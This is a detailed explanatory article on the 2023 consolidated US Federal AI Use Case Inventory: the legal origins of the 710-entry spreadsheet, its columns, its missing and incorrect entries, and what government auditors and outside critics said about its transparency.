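# The 2023 consolidated US Federal AI Use Case Inventory: contents and critiques

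## Why federal agencies had to list their uses of AI

The consolidated Federal AI Use Case Inventory is a government-wide list of the ways US federal agencies use or plan to use artificial intelligence. The 2023 edition is a spreadsheet of 710 entries that the White House posted on its website AI.gov in autumn 2023. Each entry describes one AI use case, meaning a specific problem or task to which an agency applies or plans to apply AI. The agencies drew up their own lists and the White House combined them into one file, so the quality of the spreadsheet depends on the rules the agencies worked under and how carefully they followed them. Those rules go back to the last weeks of the first Trump administration.

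### The 2020 order

On December 3, 2020, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020) on how civilian agencies should use AI. Section 3 sets out nine principles, including that an agency's AI should be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable to the people who work with it, and that the agency should keep testing it and be open about it. Section 5 required each agency to draw up an inventory of its AI use cases every year, share it with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it, and publish it within 120.

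The inventory was partly a tool for enforcing the principles. Agencies also had to check whether the AI they already used complied with the order, and write a plan to fix or retire each application that did not. The inventory came first because agencies could hardly review systems they had not found.

The National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal AI work from the White House, also hoped the inventories would save money by helping officials find similar projects elsewhere in government and reuse their methods, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This purpose calls for a somewhat different list than public scrutiny does. A long catalog of ordinary projects, including planned ones, helps an official who wants to copy a colleague's chatbot, but someone whose benefits claim or border crossing depends on an algorithm mainly wants to know about that algorithm. Section 5 provided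 one list for both readers and did not require agencies to mark which entries mattered most to the public.

### Who had to report, and what

The order applied to agencies across the executive branch but exempted the Department of Defense, independent regulators, and any agency or part of an agency that works wholly within the intelligence community. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one of the exempt regulators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

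Trump's order defined the remaining agencies by reference to an existing statute instead of naming them, and it applied only to those that had AI use cases within its scope. An agency with no published list might therefore have no AI, or might have ignored the order.

The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the rest of government, defined a use case as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve, and GAO adopted that wording. Agencies therefore count problems rather than pieces of software. Under this definition, one agency could list a single image-recognition model three times because three offices use it for different jobs, while another could list several models as one entry.

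The order used the broad definition of "AI" that Congress had written into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The definition covers systems that learn from data, systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, and any set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task. Congress later adopted a different definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

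Officials did not all mean the same thing by "AI" either. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2023, Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, described AI as "statistics at scale." He conceded that the phrase leaves out older systems built from hand-written rules (House Oversight Committee, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). Martell's department did not have to file an inventory, but the same disagreement could easily arise in an agency that did. GAO gives tax preparation software as an example of rule-based AI, but an official using Martell's definition would probably leave it off the list.

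Within these limits, the order was broad. It covered AI built by an agency or by a contractor for it, stand-alone programs and components of larger systems, and existing, new and planned uses. Because planned uses were included, a total taken from an inventory may count systems that an office only hopes to have along with systems that have run for years.

### What the order left out

The White House kept four kinds of AI off the lists:

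- **Classified and sensitive uses.** Agencies had to list only "non-classified and non-sensitive" use cases. The order contains no definition of "sensitive".
- **Defense and intelligence.** Apart from exempting the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the order excluded AI in national security systems at any other agency, even where the AI was only partly in such a system. An agency could itself determine which systems these were.
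- **AI inside common commercial products.** The examples in the order are word processors and map navigation.
- **Research and development.** Agencies did not have to list AI that belonged to research and development activities.

Some of these distinctions are hard to draw in practice. Agencies had to list AI embedded in a larger system, but not AI embedded in a common commercial product. It can be hard to judge how common a product must be to qualify for this exclusion, and agencies buy a good deal of their software from commercial vendors. The research exclusion can also overlap with the rule on planned uses. If an agency's engineers are testing a model that they expect to put to work next year, officials could reasonably disagree about whether to list it as a planned use or leave it out as research.

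The research exclusion also kept a lot of activity out of the inventories. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same House Oversight Committee hearing that AI was playing a "huge role" in federally funded research, from battery materials to drug design.

The order required agencies to publish the use cases in their inventories only "to the extent practicable", and it allowed for the protection of privacy, law enforcement information and other protected material. An agency could therefore report a use case to the White House without making it public.

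Each agency judged its own compliance with nearly all of these requirements. Section 5 assigned no outside body to check whether a list was complete. Members of the public could not rely on the order to challenge an incomplete list in court, because its closing section disclaims any legally enforceable right against the government.

### A late and uneven first round

The CIO Council, made up of the chief information officers of federal agencies, wrote the instructions for the inventories. Agencies compiled their inventories and sent them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. They also posted public versions on their own websites, and AI.gov linked to those pages.

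The CIO Council had 60 days to write its instructions, so they were due by February 1, 2021, less than two weeks after Joe Biden took office. According to GAO, the council issued them in October 2021. The delay pushed back the agencies' deadlines too, because agencies had 180 days after the instructions were complete to prepare their inventories, then 120 days after completing them to publish them. On the original schedule, the public lists were due by late November 2021 at the latest. Counting from October, agencies had until the summer of 2022.

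The instructions themselves asked for little. As GAO summarizes them, an agency had to supply:

- identifying details for the use case
- a contact
- a summary
- the stage the use case had reached
- whether the public could see the entry

The template offered four choices for the stage of a use: planned, in production for less than six months, in production for less than a year, or in production for more than a year. A system that had run for four months fitted two of these. The template had no choice for pilots or retired systems.

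The council also published example scenarios to help agencies with their first inventories. *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, from the privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reproduces them. EPIC found that some agencies had complied with portions of the order by the summer of 2022.

Agencies published the first lists in June 2022. MeriTalk counted 27 departments and agencies in this round and highlighted a range of their uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to predict suicidal thoughts among people leaving military service, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to detect marine mammals by sound, and NASA to estimate hurricane wind speeds from satellite images. The Justice Department listed a tool for sorting tips from the public so that staff could act on the urgent ones in time. Almost every agency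 also reported a chatbot on its website.

Agencies published these inventories at different times and in different formats, although the National AI Initiative Office called the inventories "standardized". Some agencies left out information that the instructions required, and GAO's audit of this round later found gaps or errors in most of the lists it examined. To compare two departments, a reader had to find both pages and then work out whether their entries described the same sort of thing. The news site FedScoop eventually compiled its own combined list.

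### The Stanford study and the 2022 statute

On December 20, 2022, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper by Lawrence, Cui and Ho on how far the government had carried out its own AI mandates. Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chair, said at the House Oversight Committee hearing that the paper had found that many agencies had not posted an inventory and that others had omitted important uses, including a facial recognition program at the Department of Homeland Security. She also quoted its broader criticism of "weak and inconsistent implementation" of the legal requirements.

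The omissions are arguably the more troubling finding. Anyone can see that an agency has posted no list, but readers can notice that a system is missing from a list only if they already know about the system. Most of the public learns about such systems from lists like these.

However, a missing list is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because agencies without AI had nothing to report. It can also be unclear whether an agency had AI to report. The Department of Housing and Urban Development told GAO that it had no AI use cases in fiscal year 2022, but at the September 2023 hearing Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said it used an AI chatbot to deal with the public. The department may have started using the chatbot after it answered GAO, or officials may have regarded it as a common commercial product, and either explanation would be consistent with the rules.

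The inventory became a legal requirement three days after the Stanford paper appeared. The Advancing American AI Act took effect on December 23, 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to AGORA's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws. Its section 7225, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, gave the director of OMB 60 days, until February 21, 2023, to start requiring an inventory from the head of each agency. The requirement runs for five years. Congress kept the order's phrase "current and planned uses" and its requirement that agencies share their lists with each other.

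The Act changed little for an official filling in the form, but it gave the inventory a firmer legal basis. A president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute before it expires. The Act also made one person, the director of OMB, responsible for making the agencies comply, in consultation with the CIO Council and other bodies. Under the order, the council had to set the format and each agency had to comply. When a later executive order replaced the 2020 arrangements, OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) could still cite section 7225 as a basis for the annual exercise.

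Congress also required OMB to consider the older principles when it wrote its general guidance on AI for agencies. The requirement is in Section 7224, which CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* reprint.

### "Delinquent"

That general guidance was the main complaint when the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation met on September 14, 2023. By then, agencies were working on a second round of inventories under new instructions. The next day, the subcommittee's Republican majority published its summary, *Hearing Wrap Up* (House Oversight Committee, 2023), which called the Biden administration "delinquent in complying with laws and regulations" on federal AI use.

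Mace's criticism was only partly about the inventories. Her main complaint concerned a different law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to give agencies guidance on buying and using AI. She said the guidance was more than two years late. OMB had issued neither a draft nor a final version when she spoke. By the dates in GAO's report, the draft, due in June 2021, was more than two years late, but the final version was nine days short of being two years late.

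When the inventories came up, the White House barely defended them. Mace told Prabhakar that the press had rightly criticized them as inconsistent and incomplete, and asked what her office was doing about it. Prabhakar called the cataloging "very much work in progress", according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, cited the Stanford paper, by then nine months old, and asked her to pledge to work toward consistent, complete and accurate inventories. She agreed that the public ought to know how agencies use AI and spoke of "important progress", but did not give a date.

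## What the 2023 list contained

About four weeks after Prabhakar testified, reporters found the consolidated spreadsheet on AI.gov.

### Publication on AI.gov

Alder and Heilweil (2023) reported the upload for FedScoop in *U.S. government discloses more than 700 AI use cases*. A short OrangeSlices AI notice (2023) with the same title points to their story and dates it October 13, 2023. The exact day of the upload is unclear, but the file was public by then, 17 days before President Biden signed his own executive order on AI on October 30.

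Digital Government Hub's catalog entry for the file, *Government Uses of AI Repository* (2023), gives an earlier date, listing the file as last updated on September 1, 2023. That date probably comes from AI.gov's page on federal uses, *The Government is Using AI to Better Serve the Public* (2023), which is marked "Current as of September 1, 2023". The simplest explanation is that the White House stopped adding entries on September 1 and published the list some weeks later.

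The White House was rebuilding AI.gov at the time, and the front page still listed a new site as "coming soon". Visitors could only download the spreadsheet, so FedScoop posted a version readable in a browser. OMB did not answer Alder and Heilweil when they asked why it had published the file when it did. The coming executive order is a plausible reason, since FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies' AI use case disclosures* cites a former White House official who said the inventories were partly meant to inform policy.

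The single file made the inventories easier to use. Lynne Parker, who worked on the 2020 order and served as an AI official under both Trump and Biden, told Alder and Heilweil that the point of collecting the use cases was to have them "in one spot" for analysis. The Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes the 2023 spreadsheet alongside the newer data.

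### The 2023 instructions

The agencies had worked from new instructions that the CIO Council published in January 2023, according to a summary by GovCDOIQ. The council asked agencies to list AI that served their mission, their decision-making or the public, and kept the order's exclusions. It also partly defined "sensitive", which the order had left undefined. According to FedScoop, agencies were to leave out uses whose disclosure might endanger privacy, law enforcement, national security or "other protected interests", a phrase that leaves much to an agency's judgment.

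Agencies shared their lists with each other on MAX, an internal government website. The council had set a deadline of March 22, 2022 for this in the first round, but its public guidance for 2023 gave no deadline, according to FedScoop. As a result, agencies finished at different times. The Treasury Department's list, for example, is dated May 2023, so some of the information in a file "current as of September 1" was already months old.

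OMB compiled the lists, but a spokesperson told FedScoop in August 2023 that each agency was ultimately responsible for the accuracy of its own inventory.

### The ten columns

The spreadsheet had one row for each use case and ten columns. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the 2023 file with the two later editions and list the columns in order:

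1. use case ID
2. department code
3. agency
4. office
5. title
6. summary
7. development stage
8. techniques
9. source code
10. department

Half of these columns only identify the entry or place it in the government. The "department" column names the parent body, while the "agency" column, which is easy to misread, names a unit within it, called a bureau in later editions. The number of agencies therefore depends on which column is counted.

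Each ID combined an agency's abbreviation, a four-digit number and the year 2023, so a system could not keep the same ID in the next edition. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the 2023 file as having no unique identifiers. Das and colleagues report both the column and its format, so they are probably right that the file had IDs, but these were of little use for following a system from year to year, as Brookings wanted to do.

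The other five columns describe the AI. The title, summary, development stage and techniques (the kind of AI involved) were all open text. The source code column corresponds to later questions that asked for a link to publicly available code. The government did not publish a data dictionary with the file, which would have defined each column, its permitted answers and when an agency had to fill it in. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether two agencies meant the same thing by "development", or whether an agency had to state a technique.

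The consolidated file also lacked information that agencies had been told to collect. The CIO Council's latest guidance required details of the vendors and contractors involved, according to FedScoop, and some agencies had published them. The file had no column for these details, so it did not show whether a contractor or the agency's own staff had built a system. It also had no column for a contact, although the original instructions had asked for one. The Education Department had volunteered what it spent on its only use case, but the file had no column for spending.

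The list also had no column for a use's purpose or its effect on the public. Earlier in 2023, the Responsible AI Institute's *Federal Government AI Use Cases* had sorted the first round of entries in a database by type of AI, purpose, project length and public impact. With the consolidated file, its researcher would not have had to gather the lists, but she would still have had to do most of the sorting.

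### Two entries from the Treasury

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) gives an idea of the material that went into the government-wide file. This public list had three columns for name, summary and production stage. The table below shows what it provides on two Treasury chatbots for each of the government-wide file's ten columns.

| Column in the 2023 file | TAS Virtual Assistant | Account Management Chatbot |
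|---|---|---|
| Use case ID | None | None |
| Department code | Follows from the department | Follows from the department |
| Agency | Internal Revenue Service (IRS), judging by the summary | Not named in the entry |
| Office | Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS), judging by the title | Not named in the entry |
| Title | TAS Virtual Assistant | Account Management Chatbot |
| Summary | Will direct taxpayers to helpful pages on IRS and TAS websites | Matches what a user types to an intent and returns the relevant article |
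| Development stage | Initiation | Operation and Maintenance |
| Techniques | No column; none named in the summary | No column; the summary mentions natural language understanding |
| Source code | No column | No column |
| Department | Treasury | Treasury |

The compilers could easily have supplied the ID, department and department code. But unless Treasury gave OMB more than it published, they had nothing to enter under source code, and the summary was their only possible source for the second chatbot's technique.

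The two summaries also differ in focus, with the first explaining what the chatbot will do for taxpayers and the second mostly describing how the software works. Both are reasonable responses to a request for a "summary", but neither indicates how many people use the chatbot or how often it sends them to the wrong page.

The second summary does name the product behind the chatbot, an "intent engine" from eGain. Another Treasury entry describes a translation tool as a commercial off-the-shelf product that uses Amazon technology. A reader could therefore learn about a vendor from a summary if the agency happened to mention it. Another department might have left out the translation tool under the exclusion for common commercial products.

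Treasury's four-page document used stage labels from more than one set of terms. "Initiation" and "Operation and Maintenance" resemble the terms that the CIO Council defined for the 2024 inventory, but another entry is marked "In production: less than one year", an option from the first round's template. Given that a single department mixed its terms in such a short document, the inconsistency of the combined file is unsurprising.

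### How many uses, and whose

The file contained 710 entries, which Parker told Alder and Heilweil was at the "low end" of what she had expected. Das and colleagues cite a 2020 census that identified 157 AI uses at 64 of 142 federal agencies. The difference between the two counts is a poor measure of growth because outside researchers produced the 2020 figure, while agencies reported the 2023 one under a broad definition that included planned uses.

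Cate Burgan wrote in MeriTalk that agencies had reported 757 uses in 2023. FedScoop gives 710, as do Das and colleagues, who worked from the file. The higher number is probably a slip, since OMB had just announced a 2024 total of 1,757, which ends in the same three digits.

The Departments of Energy and Health and Human Services (HHS) contributed the most entries. Each disclosed more than 150 uses, according to Alder and Heilweil, so together they supplied at least 42 percent of the list. The Department of Education disclosed one.

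The distribution among the rest is clearer from a later audit. For GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), auditors examined 11 agencies that had 571 entries in total in 2023, about 80 percent of the file. The 11 were:

- the Departments of Commerce, Energy, HHS, Homeland Security, the Interior, State and Veterans Affairs
- the General Services Administration
- NASA
- the National Science Foundation
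- the Office of Personnel Management

Besides Energy and HHS, the other nine agencies had at most 269 entries, or about 30 each on average. All the remaining agencies in the government had 139 combined.

A high count is weak evidence that an agency used AI heavily, because agencies could split one system into several entries and some reported more diligently than others. Energy's count also depended on where its officials drew the line between research and operations, and it fell the next year after the CIO Council clarified that rule. Alder and Heilweil wrote that some agencies had done more both "to deploy and document" their AI, but the totals do not separate the two.

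Sources also give different numbers of participating agencies. Brookings counts 21 that submitted use cases in 2023, of which 13 were large (more than 15,000 employees) and eight were midsize. None had fewer than 1,000 employees. FedScoop gives 27, which is the number of agencies listed on AI.gov as having inventories. MeriTalk had reported the same number for the first round. Both figures can be right, because an agency could be listed on AI.gov without having any entries in the 2023 spreadsheet. It might have posted an inventory in 2022 and nothing since, or a notice that it had no AI to report. Brookings's count is therefore the appropriate one for the contents of the 2023 file.

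### What the AI did

The White House chose five examples for *The Government is Using AI to Better Serve the Public*:

- The Patent and Trademark Office helped its examiners find earlier inventions and documents relevant to a new application.
- The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration analyzed urban heat islands, built-up areas that get much hotter than their surroundings.
- The Social Security Administration sped up decisions on disability benefits by identifying medical evidence that met its requirements.
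- The Department of Energy estimated soil moisture with machine learning, which helps in forecasting droughts, floods and forest fires.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs sorted veterans' written comments into topics so that staff could spot trends and handle individual cases.

A bad soil moisture estimate might make a flood forecast worse, whereas a mistake in the Social Security system could delay the income of someone too ill to work. The inventory would have described both uses in the same ten columns. The 2023 file had no label for AI that might affect people's rights or safety, and Das and colleagues confirm that such classifications began with the 2024 edition. The White House wrote on the same page that it was "establishing strong guardrails" for federal AI, but the spreadsheet had no column for agencies to describe their safeguards or tests.

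The selection is also flattering, as one would expect from a page addressed to the public. None of the five examples involves policing, border control or surveillance. Readers had to go through the summaries to find such uses.

### Blank and inconsistent answers

Many agencies left the more informative columns empty. Das and colleagues found that only 44.4 percent of the 710 entries, about 315, named a technique. That left roughly 395 without one, which matches the "nearly 400" that Alder and Heilweil had reported when the file came out.

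Even the 44.4 percent may be slightly too high. Alder and Heilweil found uninformative answers such as "Artificial Intelligence Unknown". Under Das and colleagues' rules, a bare "unknown" is a non-answer, but most other text counts as an answer whatever its content, so a phrase like this one would probably count too.

Where agencies did answer, the detail varied widely. Some wrote only "Natural Language Processing", which covers anything from a simple chatbot to a system for reading medical records. Others named specific methods, such as regression or convolutional neural networks (models often used on images). In 2025 agencies had to choose from a fixed list, and nearly all of them did, but Das and colleagues point out that a choice such as "classical machine learning" is less informative than the better free-text answers from 2023.

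The gaps in the development stage column matter more to anyone citing the total. Alder and Heilweil found that hundreds of entries had no stage. Others had terms such as "development" or "pilot", with no common definition. This was the only column that could separate planned uses from working systems, so readers cannot tell from the file how many of the 710 uses were in operation.

It is hard to tell why a given answer is blank. The agency may have skipped the question or not been required to answer it, or the answer may have been lost when the lists were merged. The compilers did leave out contractor details that agencies had published. Without a data dictionary, Das and colleagues could not determine which answers were required in 2023, so they limited that part of their study to the two later years.

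GAO found empty fields and duplicate entries when it checked the inventory data for 2023 and 2024. Because of the duplicates, a count of rows may somewhat overstate the number of distinct uses. GAO still judged the data reliable enough for a general overview of how many uses agencies had reported.

### Generative AI in 2023

The agencies drew up these lists within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the file gives an early view of the government's use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. GAO counted 32 generative AI uses among the 571 entries from the 11 agencies it reviewed, or about 6 percent. Seven of those agencies had at least one: Commerce, Energy, HHS, Homeland Security, State, Veterans Affairs and NASA.

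The spreadsheet had no column for generative AI, and more than half of the techniques were missing, so GAO could not filter for generative uses. Its auditors read the entries, including their names and summaries, and picked out every use that might qualify. They then asked the agencies to check the results and made corrections. Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so its figure is based only on GAO's reading.

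This procedure makes the count of 32 more reliable than one based on the spreadsheet alone, but it is still approximate. The auditors could have missed a generative system if its summary was vague and the agency did not point it out. GAO also chose these agencies because they had reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, so the proportion cannot be applied to all 710 entries, where it was probably lower.

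## Missing, mistaken and withdrawn entries

Alder and Heilweil compared the White House's spreadsheet with FedScoop's own combined list of the inventories agencies had already published. More than 20 uses posted by Energy, HHS, the State Department and the National Archives appeared to be missing from the spreadsheet.

### Uses that dropped out of the consolidated file

The agencies had disclosed these uses, so the fault lay in the consolidated file or in how its compilers received the lists. Alder and Heilweil asked OMB about the discrepancies and got no reply. The missing uses amount to only about 3 percent of the file.

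Timing may explain some of the missing entries. The National Archives did not say it would post its inventory until reporters asked about the requirement, according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, published in August 2023, so its list could easily have missed a September 1 cutoff. State had entered several uses twice under different bureaus, and the compilers may have merged some of them, although GAO still found duplicates in the data. Neither explanation obviously fits Energy or HHS, but those two departments had the most entries that could have been dropped.

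AI.gov was also late in linking to some agency inventories. NASA told FedScoop that it had sent its inventory to the White House, but links to the NASA and Office of Personnel Management inventories seem to have appeared only on August 16. The CIO Council expected each agency to request a link by emailing its OMB contact.

### Agencies with no public list

OMB told FedScoop in August 2023 that an agency without AI had to post a statement saying so. Every agency covered by the order should therefore have published an inventory or a statement. But AI.gov listed 27 agencies, while the Stanford researchers had estimated that the requirement applied to more than 70 parent-level agencies.

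An OMB spokesperson acknowledged "issues with reporting" and noted that small agencies had to take part for the first time in 2023. The Selective Service System, which registers people for a possible military draft, was still preparing its first inventory. The Federal Housing Finance Agency had filed its list on the government's internal site but had not yet published one. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electric utility, had compiled a list and was reviewing it for security reasons. Amtrak declined to comment.

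### Uses that agencies left off their own lists

Larger agencies had gaps too. FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, also from August 2023, checked the inventories of more than 20 large agencies for uses that the agencies had disclosed elsewhere. All the gaps it found were in the agencies' own lists.

The Transportation Security Administration had one entry, an algorithm for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports. It did not list its facial recognition program, which is far more controversial. The agency's parent department, Homeland Security, did not respond.

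The Department of Housing and Urban Development maintained that it had no AI, but a February 2020 report to a federal advisory body had identified a prototype chatbot there, and in December 2020 the department wrote that its housing finance arm would add AI chatbots. Agencies had to list planned uses as well as current ones, so a late launch would not easily explain the missing entry. The department may have dropped the plan, but it did not answer FedScoop's questions.

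In an inventory dated May 2023, the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported that it had checked its information systems and found no AI. The same month, it announced that it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson told FedScoop that "phase one" of the inventory had concentrated on AI that made the agency's internal operations more efficient, but the 2020 order does not limit inventories to such uses.

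The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left out several uses that its staff had described in a July 2022 presentation. A spokesperson said they were "still in development", a more defensible explanation because the order did not clearly distinguish planned uses from research.

Agencies also searched for AI in different ways. The EPA, the General Services Administration and the Department of Education asked their offices to report their AI uses, while the Department of Labor found most of its uses through its own AI center. An inventory compiled from office reports will omit any use that an office forgets or does not consider AI.

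### Redactions and sensitive uses

The Department of Transportation redacted many entries but kept them on its list, which at least shows that those uses exist. Alder and Heilweil give neither a count nor an explanation from the department. The order allowed agencies to withhold protected information, so the redactions may have been proper.

The public cannot tell when an agency leaves an entire entry out of its inventory. A February 2024 GAO report on the Department of Homeland Security described how the department prepared its 2022 inventory. Its component agencies submitted 79 uses, and the department published 21. Reviewers removed uses that did not meet the criteria, including those that a component had marked as sensitive and those that were purely research. Many of these removals were probably correct, but the public could not check them from the published list.

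John Davisson, an attorney at EPIC, similarly told FedScoop that agencies interpret the exemptions themselves and that the public "can't easily test those withholdings" the way it can under the Freedom of Information Act.

Omissions matter most in law enforcement. The Justice Department's 2022 inventory was one page long and listed a single FBI use, the system for sorting tips about crimes. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, concluded that law enforcement inventories were not providing the promised transparency. The committee recommended narrowing the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses.

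Some sensitive uses appeared later, including facial comparison tools, which Homeland Security had added to its inventory by November 9, 2023, according to a notice from EPIC (2023). Ben Winters, a senior counsel at EPIC, called the department's late and incomplete reporting "concerning".

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles immigration applications for the department, then added several tools to the inventory, including one for detecting fraud and one that labels pages of evidence in an application. The labeling tool had apparently already appeared on an outside technology council's website, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security updates AI inventory with multiple immigration-related use cases*. The agency did not respond to FedScoop. This was at least the department's third major update in a few months, although the inventory was supposed to be annual.

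In January 2024 the Justice Department added to its inventory an FBI project using Amazon Rekognition, software that analyzes images and video and can recognize faces. Neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition feature, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The project was in its "initiation" phase, so the department may have been promptly reporting a new use rather than correcting an earlier omission.

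The government-wide file was current as of September 1, 2023, so it presumably lacked all of these additions.

### A count from outside government

*Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government*, by Cary Coglianese and Xianli Fu, quantifies the missing uses. Fu, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, did the research in 2023 under Coglianese, a law professor. The project covered 239 agencies and subagencies and found 753 uses at 87 of them.

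| Where the uses turned up | Uses | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories linked from AI.gov | 410 | 20 parent agencies |
| Inventories not on AI.gov | 182 | 4 parent agencies |
| Google searches of agency websites | 122 | 53 |
| Law reviews and journals | 39 | 21 |

The last two rows total 161 uses missing from every inventory, or about 21 percent of all uses. Some of these omissions may have been lawful. The project left out defense and national security agencies, but it did not list independent regulators, which the order also exempted, among its stated exclusions. A web page or journal article may also describe research, an abandoned project or a common commercial product, which agencies did not necessarily have to list.

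The count can also be too low, because a search of public documents cannot find a system that nobody has written about. The project also seems to have relied on some older inventories, since Coglianese and Fu give HHS 50 uses, while the file released in October lists more than 150 for the department.

The Energy figures reflect better on the White House. The inventories on AI.gov included 45 of the department's uses, and Fu found another 117 in an inventory that AI.gov did not list, for a total of 162. The consolidated file had more than 150 for Energy, so its compilers seem to have captured most of the uses that a reader following AI.gov's links would have missed.

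### Entries that were wrong

In the summer of 2023, the Department of Transportation's own inventory listed the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organization as using ChatGPT for "code writing assistance". The entry listed the use as less than a year old. The FAA replied that it did not use ChatGPT "in any of its systems, including air traffic systems" and that the entry "was made in error", according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. The department deleted the entry after FedScoop asked about it.

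The denial does not fully settle whether the entry was accurate, because a programmer can use ChatGPT for help with code without making it part of an air traffic system. The entry also included details about how long the use had been going on, which would be odd for an accidental entry. It may still have been false, but either way, the deletion left readers of the inventory with no explanation.

GAO's February 2024 report describes a different kind of mistake at Homeland Security. In 2022, the department listed two AI uses for cybersecurity, both at its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). One was Automated Scoring and Feedback, which rates how much confidence to place in reports of cyber threats. In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that the system was not AI.

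The department's technology office responded that the tool met the order's broad definition, but GAO sided with the staff. Candice Wright, the GAO director responsible for the review, told Federal News Network that the tool had "a predictive modeling component, but certainly was not AI". Her claim is debatable, because the order's definition covers systems that learn from data, as many predictive models do. The case is at least as clear an example of a loose definition as of carelessness.

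The department's handling of the entry is harder to defend. Its technology office relied on component agencies to decide what counted as AI, and some did not reply when the office asked for revisions. CISA's engineers told GAO they did not understand how to get a system removed from the inventory. The tool was still on the department's public list in November 2023, so the consolidated file probably included it too.

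Wright attributed such errors to a rush to submit entries and to people who lacked the background to judge what was AI. GAO thought that one wrong entry out of two raised questions about the reliability of Homeland Security's whole inventory, though two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to check its submissions. In October 2024 it issued guidance that made an inventory manager in each component responsible for accuracy, and GAO closed the recommendation.

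### The State Department's deletions

The State Department listed a use called "forecasting", which it described as applying statistical models to COVID cases and to "violent events in relation to tweets". A spokesperson said in 2023 that the department had ended this pilot, which had tested whether social media activity overseas was related to the activity of violent extremist groups. The department did not explain why it ended the pilot or answer questions about the system's accuracy, according to FedScoop's *State Department shutters AI-based project*.

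The pilot stayed listed on State's website. Alder and Heilweil then found that the consolidated file still included at least one use that State had told FedScoop was discontinued, almost certainly this pilot. The error began with State, whose inventory gave little more than each use's name, a summary and the responsible office, so the compilers could not have learned from it that a project had ended.

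In April 2024, the State Department deleted the forecasting entry and eight others. The table follows the descriptions in FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*.

| Use | What State had said about it | Entries deleted | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicted COVID cases and violent events | 1 | 0 |
| Facebook Ad Test Optimization System | Collected media clips from around the world | 1 | 0 |
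| Global Audience Segmentation Framework | Analyzed embassies' reports on media clips | 1 | 0 |
| Measurement and evaluation of public outreach | Summarized the department's digital content worldwide | 1 | 0 |
| Behavioral analytics for online surveys | Added sentiment analysis to what people reported about themselves | 2 | 0 |
| Verified Imagery Pilot Project | Checked aid deliveries in places staff could not reach | 1 | 0 |
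| Word search tool | Found terms similar to a root word | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis of diplomatic cables | Read and processed the text of cables | 1 | 1 |

The last two uses each had only a duplicate entry deleted, which is ordinary tidying. A copy of the State Department's inventory page saved in January 2025 still listed a tool that analyzed cables to find gaps in crisis training (State Department, 2025). The other seven deletions removed six uses from the page entirely.

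State did not tell FedScoop why it removed the six entries. It may have decided that some of them were not AI, in which case it was correcting its list. But the forecasting pilot had existed and then ended, so unless it had never belonged on the list, deleting it removed from State's website a record that the department had tried to predict violence from tweets.

OMB had issued draft guidance about a week earlier that would bar agencies from deleting retired uses. State may have wanted to remove old projects before the rule became final, or the draft may have prompted officials to check their list. OMB declined to comment. The final guidance kept the ban but let agencies remove uses that no longer met the criteria for inclusion.

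State's deletions did not change the 2023 consolidated file. The outdated forecasting entry makes that file less accurate as a list of current uses but also preserves evidence of the pilot.

An agency can tidy its inventory without losing this kind of information. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) merged two entries on detecting network threats, it published the numbers of the old entries and the new one. It also kept information about uses from earlier inventories, including those it had never deployed. Das and colleagues similarly recommend that the whole government use permanent identifiers, link renamed or merged entries, and keep retired uses visible.

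### What the critics wanted

Lynne Parker was the most positive of the experts FedScoop interviewed about the file. She thought it "super important" that people could see the variety of uses in one place. She had reservations about the low total, and also doubted whether OMB could effectively oversee such a wide range of uses. She thought the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles from 2022, might not address many of them.

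Winters thought the trouble started with the rules. He told Alder and Heilweil that the definitions were "a little bit squishy" and enforcement was "somewhat nonexistent", which left the official in charge at each agency with "carte blanche". The dispute over CISA's scoring tool supports his view of the definitions, as does the SBA's reply his view of enforcement, since the agency narrowed the order on its own and nobody seems to have stopped it.

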